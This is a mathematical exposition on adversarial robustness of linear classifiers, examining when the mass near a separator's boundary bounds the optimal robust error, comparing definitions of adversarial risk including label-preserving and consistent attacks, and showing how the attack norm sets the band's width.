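*Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) uses step 2 in a proof about training, together with the upper bound R₀ + B_ε. If h* has a small natural error, the two bounds show that its band mass nearly determines the optimal robust error. But h* is usually unknown. Step 3 avoids this by taking a minimum over all separators, which can make the bound useless.

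For any other separator g, the mass in g's band gives a lower bound only on g's own robust error, so the argument does not show that the optimal robust error is at least B_ε(g).

### When a separator's bound is exact

The robust error is the band mass plus the far error, so R_ε(h) = B_ε(h) exactly when h makes no mistakes outside its band. This holds if the labels come from h itself, so that y = sign(w·x + b) for every input.

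Suppose the inputs are standard normal in d dimensions, the labels are y = sign(x₁), and an ℓ2 adversary has ε = 0.5. The band mass and robust error of the separator sign(x₁) are then both 2Φ(0.5) − 1 ≈ 0.383.

The hyperplane x₁ = 0 labels every unperturbed input correctly, but it does not have the lowest robust error. Moving the hyperplane to x₁ = 0.5 leaves every input with label −1 on the correct side and more than 0.5 away from it. The adversary then succeeds only on inputs with x₁ between 0 and 1, which have probability Φ(1) − ½ = 0.341. The new separator mislabels 19% of unperturbed inputs, but its robust error is lower because its band, though still of width 1, covers less of the area under the bell curve.

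No linear separator does better. Consider sign(u·x − t) with ‖u‖₂ = 1 and, by symmetry, t ≥ 0. Call an input safe if the classifier gives its true label to every point within distance ε. Safe inputs with label +1 satisfy u·x > t + ε, so their probability is at most 1 − Φ(t + ε). Safe inputs with label −1 have probability at most ½, and also at most Φ(t − ε). The robust error is therefore at least

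Φ(t + ε) − min(½, Φ(t − ε)).

This expression falls as t grows to ε and rises afterwards. Its minimum, Φ(2ε) − ½, is the value that the shifted hyperplane attains.

In *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) proves a limit on such shifts for one-dimensional inputs. If the input determines the label and the inputs have a continuous, positive density on an interval, at least one classifier with the lowest possible robust error has its boundary points within ε of the true boundary. In the normal example with d = 1, the best threshold is exactly ε from the true boundary.

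### The mass near the Bayes boundary

A separator can have robust error below B, the fraction of the data within ε of the Bayes classifier's boundary. In the normal example, B is 0.383 and a separator achieves robust error 0.341. The gap can be much larger in other examples.

Suppose the inputs are numbers and ε = 0.15. The input is −1 with probability 0.5, −0.1 with probability 0.1, and 0.1 with probability 0.4. The first two inputs have label −1, and the third has label +1. A separator with threshold t predicts +1 above t and −1 below it.

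| Separator | Natural error | Band mass | Far error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Threshold −0.07 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Threshold −0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always −1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Threshold 0 is a Bayes classifier, and half the data lies in its band. Threshold −0.3 mislabels the point at −0.1 even without an attack, but its band is empty, so its robust error is only 0.1. Even always predicting −1 gives a lower robust error than threshold 0.

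The lowest robust error that any classifier can achieve here, linear or not, is 0.1. From −0.1 the adversary can reach every number from −0.25 to 0.05, and from 0.1 every number from −0.05 to 0.25. These ranges overlap, and any label a classifier gives to a number in the overlap is wrong for one of the two points. No classifier can therefore be safe at both points, and the less probable point has probability 0.1. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) uses the general form of this fact, that the regions where a classifier is safe for different labels lie at least 2ε apart.

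A separator's band mass does not give a lower bound on the optimal robust error, even up to a constant factor. If we reduce the probability at −0.1 to m and move the rest to −1, threshold 0 has band mass 0.4 + m, while the optimal robust error is m, which can be arbitrarily close to 0.

There is no data between −0.1 and 0.1, so every threshold in that gap is a Bayes classifier, including −0.07, which is also optimal for robust error. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) resolves the ambiguity by giving each point in an empty region the label of the nearer class, which puts the threshold midway, at 0. Choosing −0.07 instead would make the misreading correct in this example, but it would not help where the data leave no gap.

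One of Frank's examples has overlapping classes and a unique Bayes boundary. On the interval from −1 to 1, label +1 has density (1 − x)/3 and label −1 has density (1 + x)/6, so label +1 is twice as common. The densities cross at x = 1/3, and the Bayes classifier predicts +1 to the left of that point.

For a robust threshold b, the balance is different. Moving b slightly to the right exposes inputs of class −1 near b + ε and makes inputs of class +1 near b − ε safe. At the best threshold these two effects cancel:

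(1 + b + ε)/6 = (1 − b + ε)/3, which gives b = (1 + ε)/3.

The robust error there is 2(1 + ε)²/9, which reaches 1/3 at ε ≈ 0.225. For any larger ε, the best classifier always predicts +1 and has robust error 1/3.

For ε up to 2/3, the mass within ε of the Bayes boundary is 8ε/9. Misreading this mass as a lower bound on the optimal robust error happens to give a true inequality at ε = 0.2, where the mass is 0.178 and the optimal robust error is 0.32. The inequality fails at ε = 0.5, where the mass is 0.444 and the optimal robust error is 1/3.

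The inference is sound if the Bayes classifier also has the lowest robust error, because its band is then the band of the optimal robust classifier. According to *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), this holds for two equally common Gaussian classes under ℓ2 perturbations, but generally not when one class is more common.

### Labels that alternate

In the paper that introduced TRADES, Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the Bayes classifier has the worst possible robust error. The inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into an even number of pieces of length ε. The labels alternate from piece to piece, starting with −1. The Bayes classifier has natural error 0, but every input lies within ε of a label switch, so the classifier's band mass and robust error are both 1.

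A classifier that always predicts +1 has no boundary, so its band is empty. It is wrong on half the inputs, with or without an adversary, so its robust error is ½. No classifier has a lower robust error, because each input x in a −1 piece can be paired with x + ε in the next piece. The two inputs have opposite labels and are less than 2ε apart, so a classifier can be robustly correct on at most one of them.

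The Bayes classifier in this example is not linear, but the constant classifier is a degenerate linear separator with w = 0 and b = 1. The optimal robust error is therefore ½ among both linear separators and all classifiers, although all the data lies near the Bayes boundary.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, give a version with random labels. The probability of label +1 follows a sine wave around ½ with period ε/2, so the adversary can always reach points where the Bayes classifier predicts either label. The Bayes classifier is therefore not robust at any point, even though a constant classifier is right half the time. They therefore judge learning methods against the classifier with the lowest robust error rather than the Bayes classifier.

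### What the Bayes band does bound

The mass in the Bayes band limits how much robustness one loses by using the Bayes classifier. Chowdhury and Urner prove that

R_ε(Bayes) ≤ optimal robust error + B_ε(Bayes),

where the optimum is over all classifiers. This follows from R_ε ≤ R₀ + B_ε, because the Bayes classifier's natural error is R* and no classifier has robust error below R*.

In the three-point example, with the boundary at 0, the inequality is 0.5 ≤ 0.1 + 0.5. When the Bayes band has high probability, a classifier with much lower robust error may exist, but is not guaranteed to. If the band has almost no probability, the Bayes classifier's robust error is close to the best possible.

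By the same reasoning, the most robust classifier has natural error at most R* + B_ε(Bayes). If the input determines the label, then R* = 0, so the most robust classifier and the Bayes classifier disagree on at most a fraction B_ε(Bayes) of inputs. With noisy labels, they can disagree on far more. Chowdhury and Urner construct a distribution where the band mass is only ε/2 but the two classifiers disagree on half the inputs.

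### Why the smallest band is empty

Step 3 of the argument does not use the Bayes classifier, so these counterexamples do not affect it. But it gives a weak bound because the minimum is zero. If w is fixed and the offset b grows, the hyperplane moves away from the data and the probability of its band tends to zero. If the inputs are bounded, the band is empty once b is large enough. Step 3 therefore shows only that the robust error is at least 0, for any distribution and any ε.

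A linear separator gives every input the same label if all the data lie on one side of its hyperplane. For any ε, the hyperplane can be placed more than ε away from all the data, so that the adversary cannot change any label and the robust error is the share of the other class. Choosing the more common label makes this error at most ½. The optimal robust error among linear separators therefore never exceeds the share of the rarer class, even when the band around a more accurate separator holds nearly all the data.

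Zhang, Peng and Yang call the underlying choice "erase or retain". Over a stretch where the Bayes label switches, a classifier can erase the switch by predicting one label throughout, which adds natural error, or retain it, which adds band mass. If the inputs are uniform, each side of the switch has length about h, and the probability of label +1 differs from ½ by about h^s there, then erasing adds about h^(s+1) and retaining adds about ε. They prove that excess natural error and band mass together are at least a constant times the smaller of these two amounts, whereas a lower bound that counts only band mass omits the error from erasing.

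### Restrictions that restore a useful bound

If b must be 0, the separating hyperplane can rotate but must pass through the origin. For standard normal inputs, which are centred there, w·x/‖w‖₂ is standard normal for every nonzero w, so every separator without an offset has ℓ2 band mass 2Φ(ε) − 1. At ε = 0.5, the robust error of every such separator is therefore at least about 0.383, whatever the labels are.

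Zou and colleagues extend this to other distributions by assuming that every two-dimensional projection of the inputs has density above a fixed constant near the origin. For p ≥ 2 and small enough ε, each band through the origin then has mass at least proportional to ε, so the optimal robust error among separators without an offset is also at least proportional to ε. Some such assumption is necessary because, if the inputs form two clusters on opposite sides of the origin, a hyperplane can pass between them with no inputs in its band.

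**Labels from a separator.** Suppose a separator g generated the labels and no separator in the class has a smaller band mass than g. Then for every h in the class,

R_ε(h) ≥ B_ε(h) ≥ B_ε(g) = R_ε(g),

so g is optimal and its band mass is exactly the optimal robust error. This applies to the normal example if we allow only hyperplanes through the origin, where 0.383 is the best possible value. Allowing an offset lowers it to 0.341.

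Even when a separator labels all the data correctly, the fraction of data in its band can exceed the best possible robust error. Suppose half the data is at (0.1, 10) with label +1 and half is at (−0.1, −10) with label −1. The separator sign(x₁) labels both points correctly, but for ε = 0.15 its band contains all the data. The separator sign(x₂) also labels both points correctly and has robust error 0 for the same ε.

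A constant classifier's natural error is at least the rarer class's share, so capping natural error at a value τ below that share rules out constant classifiers. Every separator with natural error at most τ has robust error at least B_min(τ), the smallest band mass among such separators. In the normal example with offsets allowed, the hyperplane can move no further than x₁ = 0.253 under a cap of 0.1, and B_min(0.1) = 0.372.

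The cap also leads to a bound on separators that exceed it, because their robust error is more than τ. Hence, for any τ we choose,

optimal robust error among linear separators ≥ min(τ, B_min(τ)).

In the normal example, the best choice is τ ≈ 0.286, which gives a lower bound of 0.286, while the true optimum is 0.341. In the three-point example, the same idea gives the exact optimum of 0.1, because a separator that labels all three points correctly has band mass at least 0.1, and any other separator has natural error at least 0.1.

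A strict cap on excess natural error can also raise the best achievable robust error. Zhang, Peng and Yang measure this effect for general classifiers. In one case they cover, the probability of label +1 changes at a bounded rate and is within t of ½ for at most a fraction of order √t of inputs. With unlimited data, the worst-case excess of the robust error over R* is then of order ε^(3/4) without a cap, but rises to order ε^(1/2) if the excess natural error must stay below order ε^(3/2). For ε = 0.0001, these rates are 0.001 and 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

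## Perturbations that change the true label

If a perturbation moves an input across the true boundary, the true label changes, but the robust error R_ε still uses the original label. Suppose a separator c generated the labels. Then c classifies every input correctly, yet every input in its band counts as a robust error. The lower bound R_ε ≥ B_ε therefore applies even to a classifier that is never wrong. This is the main objection to reading the bound as a limit on robustness.

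In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) illustrate the objection with two inputs less than ε apart, one labeled +1 and the other −1. A classifier that labels both correctly must switch its prediction somewhere between them, and that switch counts as a weakness under the standard definition. They argue that this creates the illusion of a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

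### Three definitions and a hybrid

Let h be a classifier and c(x) the true label of x, with no label noise for now. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* classifies definitions by what they compare h(x′) with, where x′ is a point within distance ε of x. The adversary succeeds at x if some x′ satisfies the condition:

- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x), which gives R_ε.
- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x), which gives the band mass.
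- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The prediction is wrong for the point where the adversary ends up.

Suggala and colleagues propose a stricter definition than the error-region one. It requires h(x) = c(x), c(x′) = c(x) and h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the attack must turn a correct prediction into a wrong one without changing the true label.

The earlier example with standard normal inputs, labels sign(x₁) and an ℓ2 adversary with ε = 0.5 shows how far apart these definitions are:

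| Definition | Truth, sign(x₁) | Boundary moved to x₁ = 0.5 | Always −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted instance | 0.383 | 0.341 | 0.5 |
| Prediction change | 0.383 | 0.341 | 0 |
| Error region | 0 | 0.533 | 0.691 |
| Suggala and colleagues | 0 | 0.150 | 0 |

Under the first two definitions, the true labeling function has higher robust error than the shifted separator. Under the other two, its error is zero, so the best achievable error is also zero whenever that function is in the class.

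The last definition also assigns zero risk to a constant classifier, because it leaves out natural errors. Suggala and colleagues therefore minimize the natural error plus λ times their adversarial risk. They prove that if all classifiers are allowed and the reference labels come from the Bayes classifier, every minimizer is a Bayes classifier for every λ ≥ 0. The Bayes classifier has the lowest natural error and zero adversarial risk relative to itself, so it minimizes both terms, and any other minimizer must match its natural error.

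The disagreement grows with ε. When ε is large enough for the adversary to reach every input, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that a constant function minimizes the corrupted-instance risk, while the true rule minimizes the error-region risk. For some rules, even a tiny perturbation can change the label. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) consider rules that depend on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the label, so the true rule has a robust error of 1 against an adversary who can flip a single bit.

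### Classifiers that change too little

Keeping the old label can also understate a classifier's error. In the table, the shifted separator has a higher error under the error-region definition (0.533) than under the corrupted-instance one (0.341). The adversary can push an input across the true boundary to a point where h keeps its old prediction, which is now wrong. R_ε does not count this mistake. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that neither risk bounds the other in general.

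A rule that outputs +1 only if all of k chosen bits are 1 is a linear separator, since it compares their sum with k. Suppose the true rule checks 2 bits, the learned rule checks those 2 and 98 others, and the inputs are uniformly random bits. The adversary must flip 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's prediction, and about 38 to make that prediction differ from the input's original label. The adversary needs only about one flip on average to reach a point that the learned rule mislabels, because setting both of the true rule's bits to 1 makes the true label +1 while the learned rule still outputs −1. The classifier looks very robust by the first two averages, although it mislabels a quarter of unperturbed inputs.

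In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found the same failure in image classifiers. They made small perturbations that changed an image's class according to human labellers but left the model's prediction unchanged. Some of the models that failed had provable robustness guarantees for perturbations of that size. Defences against ordinary attacks made the models less accurate on these images.

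### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, give a precise way for linear separators to exclude perturbations that change the true label. They assume that the true labels depend on a score w*·x and that the learned separator is sign(w·x), both without offsets. They call an attack δ consistent if it changes the learned prediction but not the true score, and inconsistent if it changes the true score.

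If a perturbation δ leaves the score unchanged, then w*·δ = 0, so δ is orthogonal to w* and moves the input parallel to the true boundary. This condition is stricter than preserving the true label, which would let the input approach the boundary without crossing it. It also makes sense for noisy labels, because it preserves the probability of each label.

To find out when a consistent attack exists, we need the largest change it can make to the learned score. Since w*·δ = 0, we can subtract any multiple μw* from w without changing w·δ. Hölder's inequality then gives, for every number μ,

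|w·δ| = |(w − μw*)·δ| ≤ ε‖w − μw*‖q.

The best of these bounds uses the μ that makes the norm smallest. Write

D_q = min over μ of ‖w − μw*‖q,

which is the ℓq distance from w to the line through the origin and w*. By convex duality, some permitted δ changes the score by exactly εD_q. If δ is permitted then so is −δ, so the adversary can push the score in either direction. Counting arrival at the hyperplane as success, a consistent attack on x exists exactly when

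|w·x| ≤ εD_q.

Without the orthogonality constraint, the condition is |w·x| ≤ ε‖w‖q, which gives the ordinary band. Let ρ = D_q/‖w‖q, which is at most 1 because μ = 0 is one of the choices. With the constraint, the inputs open to a consistent attack form a band around the same hyperplane, with radius ρε instead of ε. If w points along w*, then ρ = 0 and no consistent attack exists.

For p = 2, the closest point on the line is the orthogonal projection of w, so D₂ = ‖w‖₂ sin θ and ρ = sin θ, where θ is the angle between w and w*. Other norms can give different ratios. For example, if w = (3, 4) and w* = (1, 0), the true rule ignores the second coordinate. Then D_q = 4 for every q, and ρ is 1 for ℓ1 attacks, 0.8 for ℓ2 and 4/7 for ℓ∞. The constraint does not weaken an ℓ1 adversary, because the best ℓ1 attack already changes only the second coordinate.

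If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, then w·x is normal with mean zero and variance wᵀΣw. The probability that a consistent attack exists is therefore

2Φ(εD_q / √(wᵀΣw)) − 1.

Vilucchio and colleagues also define a consistent robust error, the probability that some δ of size at most ε with w*·δ = 0 makes the classifier predict the wrong label. When the true score determines the label, this error equals R_{ρε}, the ordinary robust error at the smaller radius ρε. They prove that it lies between ρR_ε and R_ε for Gaussian inputs.

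High-dimensional separators can still be vulnerable when inconsistent attacks are excluded. If Σ is the identity divided by d, a typical input has ℓ2 length about 1, and the formula for p = 2 becomes 2Φ(√d ε sin θ) − 1. For any fixed ε and non-zero θ, this tends to 1 as d grows. With d = 784, ε = 0.5 and θ = 10°, it is 0.985.

Suggala and colleagues prove a related result for two Gaussian classes with means ±w* and identity covariance, where only a few coordinates of w* are non-zero. A separator that matches w* on those coordinates but gives tiny weights to many irrelevant ones can be almost as accurate as the Bayes classifier. If ‖w*‖₂ = 3 and 10,000 irrelevant coordinates have weights ±0.01, the separator's natural error is 0.0022, compared with 0.0013 for the Bayes classifier. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.18 on only the irrelevant coordinates flips more than 99% of the separator's predictions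 without changing the true score.

More training data can reduce the angle, but in the models that Vilucchio and colleagues study, even the best possible estimator leaves some misalignment when the number of examples is a fixed multiple of d. By contrast, they note that exact recovery can become possible with enough examples when the true weights are discrete or sparse.

### A separator 10° from the truth

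For standard normal inputs in two or more dimensions, an ℓ2 adversary with ε = 0.5, and an angle of 10° between w and w*, the full band again has mass 0.383. Since sin 10° ≈ 0.1736, the consistently attackable band has radius 0.0868 and mass 2Φ(0.0868) − 1 ≈ 0.069. Requiring the adversary to keep the true score unchanged therefore removes more than four fifths of the full band's mass.

About 40% of the smaller band consists of inputs that the separator already mislabels, where changing the prediction corrects it. For errors, the different ways of counting give:

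| What counts as an error | Probability |
|---|---|
| Natural error, no attack | 0.056 |
| Wrong after an attack that keeps the true score | 0.097 |
| Wrong after an attack that keeps the true label | 0.299 |
| Standard robust error | 0.383 |
| Error region | 0.432 |

The second and third rows differ so much because keeping the score is a stricter condition than keeping the label. Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is a lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, and here it is about a third of the true figure. The standard robust error, which they describe as an upper bound, is much closer.

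*Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (Shi and Ding, 2019) had earlier proposed a compromise for two Gaussian classes: limit movement along the line between the class means to a chosen amount s. With ℓ2 attacks, s = 0 gives the radius ε sin θ, and a large enough s restores the full radius ε. If the same limit is applied along w* in the 10° example, raising s from 0 to 0.1 widens the band to a radius of 0.184 and roughly doubles its mass, from 0.069 to 0.146. The result is therefore quite sensitive to how strictly changes to the true score are limited.

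### Consistent attacks on overparameterized models

Vilucchio and colleagues also examine whether extra features make consistent attacks easier. In their model, a linear rule on d hidden variables sets the labels, but the learner sees n training examples, each with p noisy features derived from those variables. The adversary perturbs the hidden variables without changing the true score.

With robust training tuned for each setting, the standard robust error and the consistent boundary error (the probability that a consistent attack overturns a correct prediction) both stay roughly level or rise slightly as p/n increases over the plotted range. The consistent robust error, which is the sum of the natural error and the consistent boundary error, falls because accuracy on unperturbed inputs improves.

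These trends don't continue forever. For logistic loss, noiseless labels and ℓ2 perturbations in both training and attack, the paper proves that the consistent boundary error eventually falls and the consistent robust error eventually rises as p/n goes to infinity. In this limit the learned score loses its correlation with the true one, so the natural error approaches ½ and fewer correct predictions are left for the attack to overturn.

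A two-layer neural network trained on data from the same model reproduced the finite-range trends. In experiments built from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, the consistent boundary error again rose with the number of features, but the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of training data. The theory assumes Gaussian inputs and lets n, p and d grow in fixed proportion, and it does not cover networks that learn their own features. The abstract in the conference listing for *On the existence of consistent adversarial attacks in high-dimensional linear classification* states that vulnerability to label-preserving perturbations grows with overparameterization, but the full paper does not support that as a general rule.

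### The case for keeping the original label

The standard definition is practical for linear separators because one can estimate R_ε from a labelled sample without knowing the true rule. The error-region risk also requires the true label of every point the adversary might reach, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts the corrupted-instance definition because those labels are usually missing. A consistent attack requires w*, which the learner is trying to find. Chowdhury and Urner propose a loss that adapts the radius at each input to the Bayes classifier's boundary, so that the Bayes classifier incurs only its natural error. They note that one cannot straightforwardly estimate this loss from a sample either, and they offer an empirical substitute.

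A second argument is that R_ε is a safe overestimate. Any restriction on the adversary leaves a subset of the original perturbations, so the error under consistent or label-preserving attacks cannot exceed R_ε. This does not extend to the error-region risk, which was larger in the 10° example. But the two can't differ by more than the mass in the truth's own band:

|R_ε(h) − error-region risk of h| ≤ B_ε(c).

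Suppose h(x′) ≠ c(x′). Then either h(x′) ≠ c(x), which is an error under R_ε, or c(x′) ≠ c(x), which puts x in the band of c. The same argument works in the other direction. The two definitions therefore differ by at most B_ε(c), and they agree if no data lies within ε of the true boundary.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest training images with different labels. It was 0.737 for MNIST, where a typical ε is 0.1, and 0.212 for CIFAR-10, where a typical ε is 0.031. In all four datasets they checked, the distance was more than twice the typical ε after they excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images. So some classifier has zero robust error on the remaining images, though it need not be linear.

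Suggala and colleagues prove that if the Bayes classifier's band has probability zero, minimizing the standard robust error over all classifiers gives a Bayes classifier. They tested this with linear separators on two squares of data, each at ℓ∞ distance 1 from the boundary, with 30% of labels flipped. The trained separator's natural error was 0.3, the lowest possible, for ε up to 1, but could be higher for larger ε. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) shows that when there is no gap between the classes, the most robust classifier's distance from the Bayes classifier is at most of order √ε, or of order ε if the Bayes classifier is regular enough. This result is for unrestricted classifiers, so it does not guarantee that the best linear separator is close to the Bayes classifier.

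A perturbed image can look like another class without being close to any image from that class, so distances between images in a dataset are not enough to determine whether a perturbation can change the true label. In a small human study, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that roughly 10% of CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original labels after a standard ℓ∞ attack, and that people scored only about 90% on the attacked images when judged by those labels. For a classifier with robust accuracy already near 90%, much of the remaining robust error may come from images whose labels should have changed.

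## How the norm sets the width of the band

The band around a linear separator is always a slab between two hyperplanes parallel to the separator's own, and the norm that limits the adversary affects only the slab's thickness. A point lies in the band when |w·x + b| ≤ ε‖w‖q, and its ordinary Euclidean distance from the hyperplane is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂. Dividing the first condition by ‖w‖₂ shows that the band contains exactly the points within Euclidean distance

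a = ε ‖w‖q / ‖w‖₂

of the hyperplane. Two norms that give the same half-width a give the same band and the same band mass. For an ℓ2 adversary the ratio ‖w‖q/‖w‖₂ is 1, so a = ε. For any other norm it depends on how the separator spreads its weight over the coordinates.

### Spread weights and single weights

Rescaling w leaves the ratio unchanged, so take ‖w‖₂ = 1. No weight is then larger than 1 in size. If q ≤ 2, each |wᵢ|^q is at least |wᵢ|², so ‖w‖q is at least 1. If q ≥ 2, the inequality reverses and ‖w‖q is at most 1. A single non-zero weight gives exactly 1 in both cases. Equal weights, each of size 1/√d, give the opposite extreme, by the power-mean inequality. Their ratio is d^(1/q − 1/2), which equals d^(1/2 − 1/p) because 1/q = 1 − 1/p. So

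- for p ≥ 2, 1 ≤ ‖w‖q/‖w‖₂ ≤ d^(1/2 − 1/p);
- for p ≤ 2, d^(1/2 − 1/p) ≤ ‖w‖q/‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.

The ratio runs from 1 to √d for ℓ∞ and from 1/√d to 1 for ℓ1. If k weights have equal size and the rest are zero, k replaces d in the formula. The earlier example w = (3, 4) has ratios 1.4 for ℓ∞ and 0.8 for ℓ1, close to the limits √2 and 1/√2 because its two weights are nearly equal.

A weight vector pointing in a random direction behaves much like an evenly spread one. Franceschi and colleagues prove that, as d grows, its ratio approaches √(2/π)·√d ≈ 0.80√d for ℓ∞ and √(2 ln d / d) for ℓ1. The logarithm appears because the ℓ1 ratio depends only on the largest weight, which is noticeably larger than a typical weight when there are many random weights.

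For standard normal inputs and a hyperplane through the origin, the band mass is 2Φ(a) − 1. With d = 100 and ε = 0.05, this gives:

| Weights | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equal weights | 0.383 | 0.040 | 0.004 |
| Random direction (approximate) | 0.31 | 0.040 | 0.01 |
| 25 equal weights, 75 zeros | 0.197 | 0.040 | 0.008 |
| One non-zero weight | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

With one non-zero weight, only one coordinate affects the score, and all three adversaries can move it by ε. With equal weights, the ℓ∞ adversary can move all 100 coordinates by ε, which takes the point a Euclidean distance of 10ε straight towards the hyperplane. The ℓ1 adversary can change the coordinates by a total of only ε, which brings the point ε/10 closer however the change is divided among them.

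The upper limit of √d also corrects the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues described the effect of an ℓ∞ attack as growing in proportion to d when the average weight size is fixed. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) that typical weights shrink like 1/√d as inputs are added, because standard initialization keeps the variance of the output constant. The effect then grows like √d. Measured as a Euclidean distance, it cannot grow faster for any linear separator. This growth is still large. With equal weights, standard normal inputs and ε = 0.05, going from 100 to 2,500 coordinates raises the ℓ∞ band mass from 0.383 to 0.988.

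Whether to prefer sparse or spread weights therefore depends on the expected attack. For linear models, *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) similarly links sparse weights to robustness against ℓ∞ attacks, but finds that a dense model can be nearly optimal against ℓ2 attacks under some assumptions about the data.

For ℓ1 attacks the preference is reversed. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, measure the evenness of a separator's weights by

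E = ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖∞),

which is 1/d for a single weight and 1 for equal weights. Multiplied by d, it is the ratio of the ℓ∞ half-width to the ℓ1 half-width at the same ε. They compared five support vector machines on spam, represented by the presence or absence of 200 terms, and on malicious PDF files, represented by counts of 114 keywords. The attacker wanted to change as few terms or keywords as possible. Accuracy fell most slowly for the machine whose training penalized the largest weight, which tends to even the weights out.

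Evenness did not predict every result, however. On the PDF data, one machine had less even weights than the standard one but resisted attack better. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the rules of that experiment, which let an attacker add keywords to a PDF but not remove them, because removal would break the file. E therefore counts some changes that the attacker could not make. The half-width formula has the same limitation, since it assumes that the adversary can move every coordinate up or down.

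Robust error depends on the natural error as well as the width of the band. Discarding coordinates can narrow an ℓ∞ band but raise the natural error, so the weights that minimize the robust error have to balance the two.

### Why radii in different norms are not comparable

The first table might suggest that an ℓ1 adversary is weak. It used ε = 0.05 for all three norms, though, and 0.05 means something different in each. Changing every one of d coordinates by t has ℓ∞ length t, ℓ2 length t√d and ℓ1 length td. For this reason Simon-Gabriel and colleagues propose scaling the radius with the norm, as ε_p = ε_∞ d^(1/p). With d = 100 and ε_∞ = 0.05, the same Gaussian example becomes:

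| Norm | Radius | Band mass, equal weights | Band mass, one weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.05 | 0.383 | 0.040 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| ℓ1 | 5 | 0.383 | above 0.999 |

For equal weights, the half-width is now ε_∞√d in every norm. For a single nonzero weight, the ℓ1 adversary previously posed no particular threat but now almost always succeeds, because it can put its whole budget of 5 into that weight's coordinate.

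This scaling favors the ℓ1 and ℓ2 adversaries, whose balls now contain the whole ℓ∞ ball. Fawzi and colleagues object to comparing norms this way, since in high dimensions the ℓ∞ ball fills only a tiny part of the ℓ2 ball. They suggest giving the two balls equal volume, which for large d means an ℓ2 radius of about 0.48 ε_∞√d. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) uses a rougher version, ε₂ = √(d/π) ε_∞, which matches an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 on MNIST with an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The exact equal-volume radius is about 1.36, and in 784 dimensions this difference gives the ℓ2 ball roughly 10⁵⁰ times the volume of the ℓ∞ ball.

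The volume of a perturbation ball is a poor guide to what an adversary can do to a linear separator, because only how far the ball extends in the direction of w matters. If the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls have equal volume, the ℓ∞ band is about twice as wide as the ℓ2 band when all the weights are equal, but narrower by a factor of about 0.48√d when only one weight is nonzero, so no conversion of radii makes the two norms equivalent for every separator.

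Image size also matters, because the same limit per coordinate allows a longer perturbation in a larger image. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) uses 224-by-224 colour images, which have 150,528 coordinates, so its ℓ∞ radius of 3/255 allows an ℓ2 length of up to about 4.6. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) fixes the average change per coordinate instead of the total. An average of 0.01 allows an ℓ1 length of about 31 on a 32-by-32 colour image and about 1,505 on a 224-by-224 one.

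Robustness in two norms can imply robustness in a third. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, Croce and Hein (2019) consider a point where a classifier withstands every ℓ1 attack of size ε₁ and every ℓ∞ attack of size ε_∞, with neither ball containing the other. For a linear separator, the score at that point must exceed both ε₁‖w‖∞ and ε_∞‖w‖₁. Multiplying these bounds and using ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁‖w‖∞ shows that the score exceeds √(ε₁ε_∞)·‖w‖₂, so the separator also withstands every ℓ2 attack of size √(ε₁ε_∞), whatever the dimension.

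With ε₁ = 1 and ε_∞ = 0.05, that ℓ2 radius is 0.224. For arbitrary classifiers, Croce and Hein's formula guarantees only 0.060 when d = 784. This guarantee is smaller because a curved boundary can enter the gaps between the vertices of the ℓ1 ball and the corners of the cube, whereas a hyperplane that misses both balls also misses their convex hull.

### The adversary against random noise

An ℓ2 adversary with budget η can move a point the full distance η towards the hyperplane. Random noise of the same length mostly moves it parallel to the hyperplane. Let n be a vector of length η in a uniformly random direction. Its component perpendicular to the hyperplane is w·n/‖w‖₂, which has the same distribution as any coordinate of n. The squares of the d coordinates add up to η², so by symmetry each has mean η²/d. The typical displacement is therefore η/√d, and noise must have length about t√d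 to move a point across a hyperplane at distance t.

The required η depends on how often the noise should cross the hyperplane. For large d, the displacement is nearly normal, and the noise crosses with probability about Φ(−t√d/η). A 1% crossing probability therefore requires η ≈ t√d/2.33 = 0.43 t√d.

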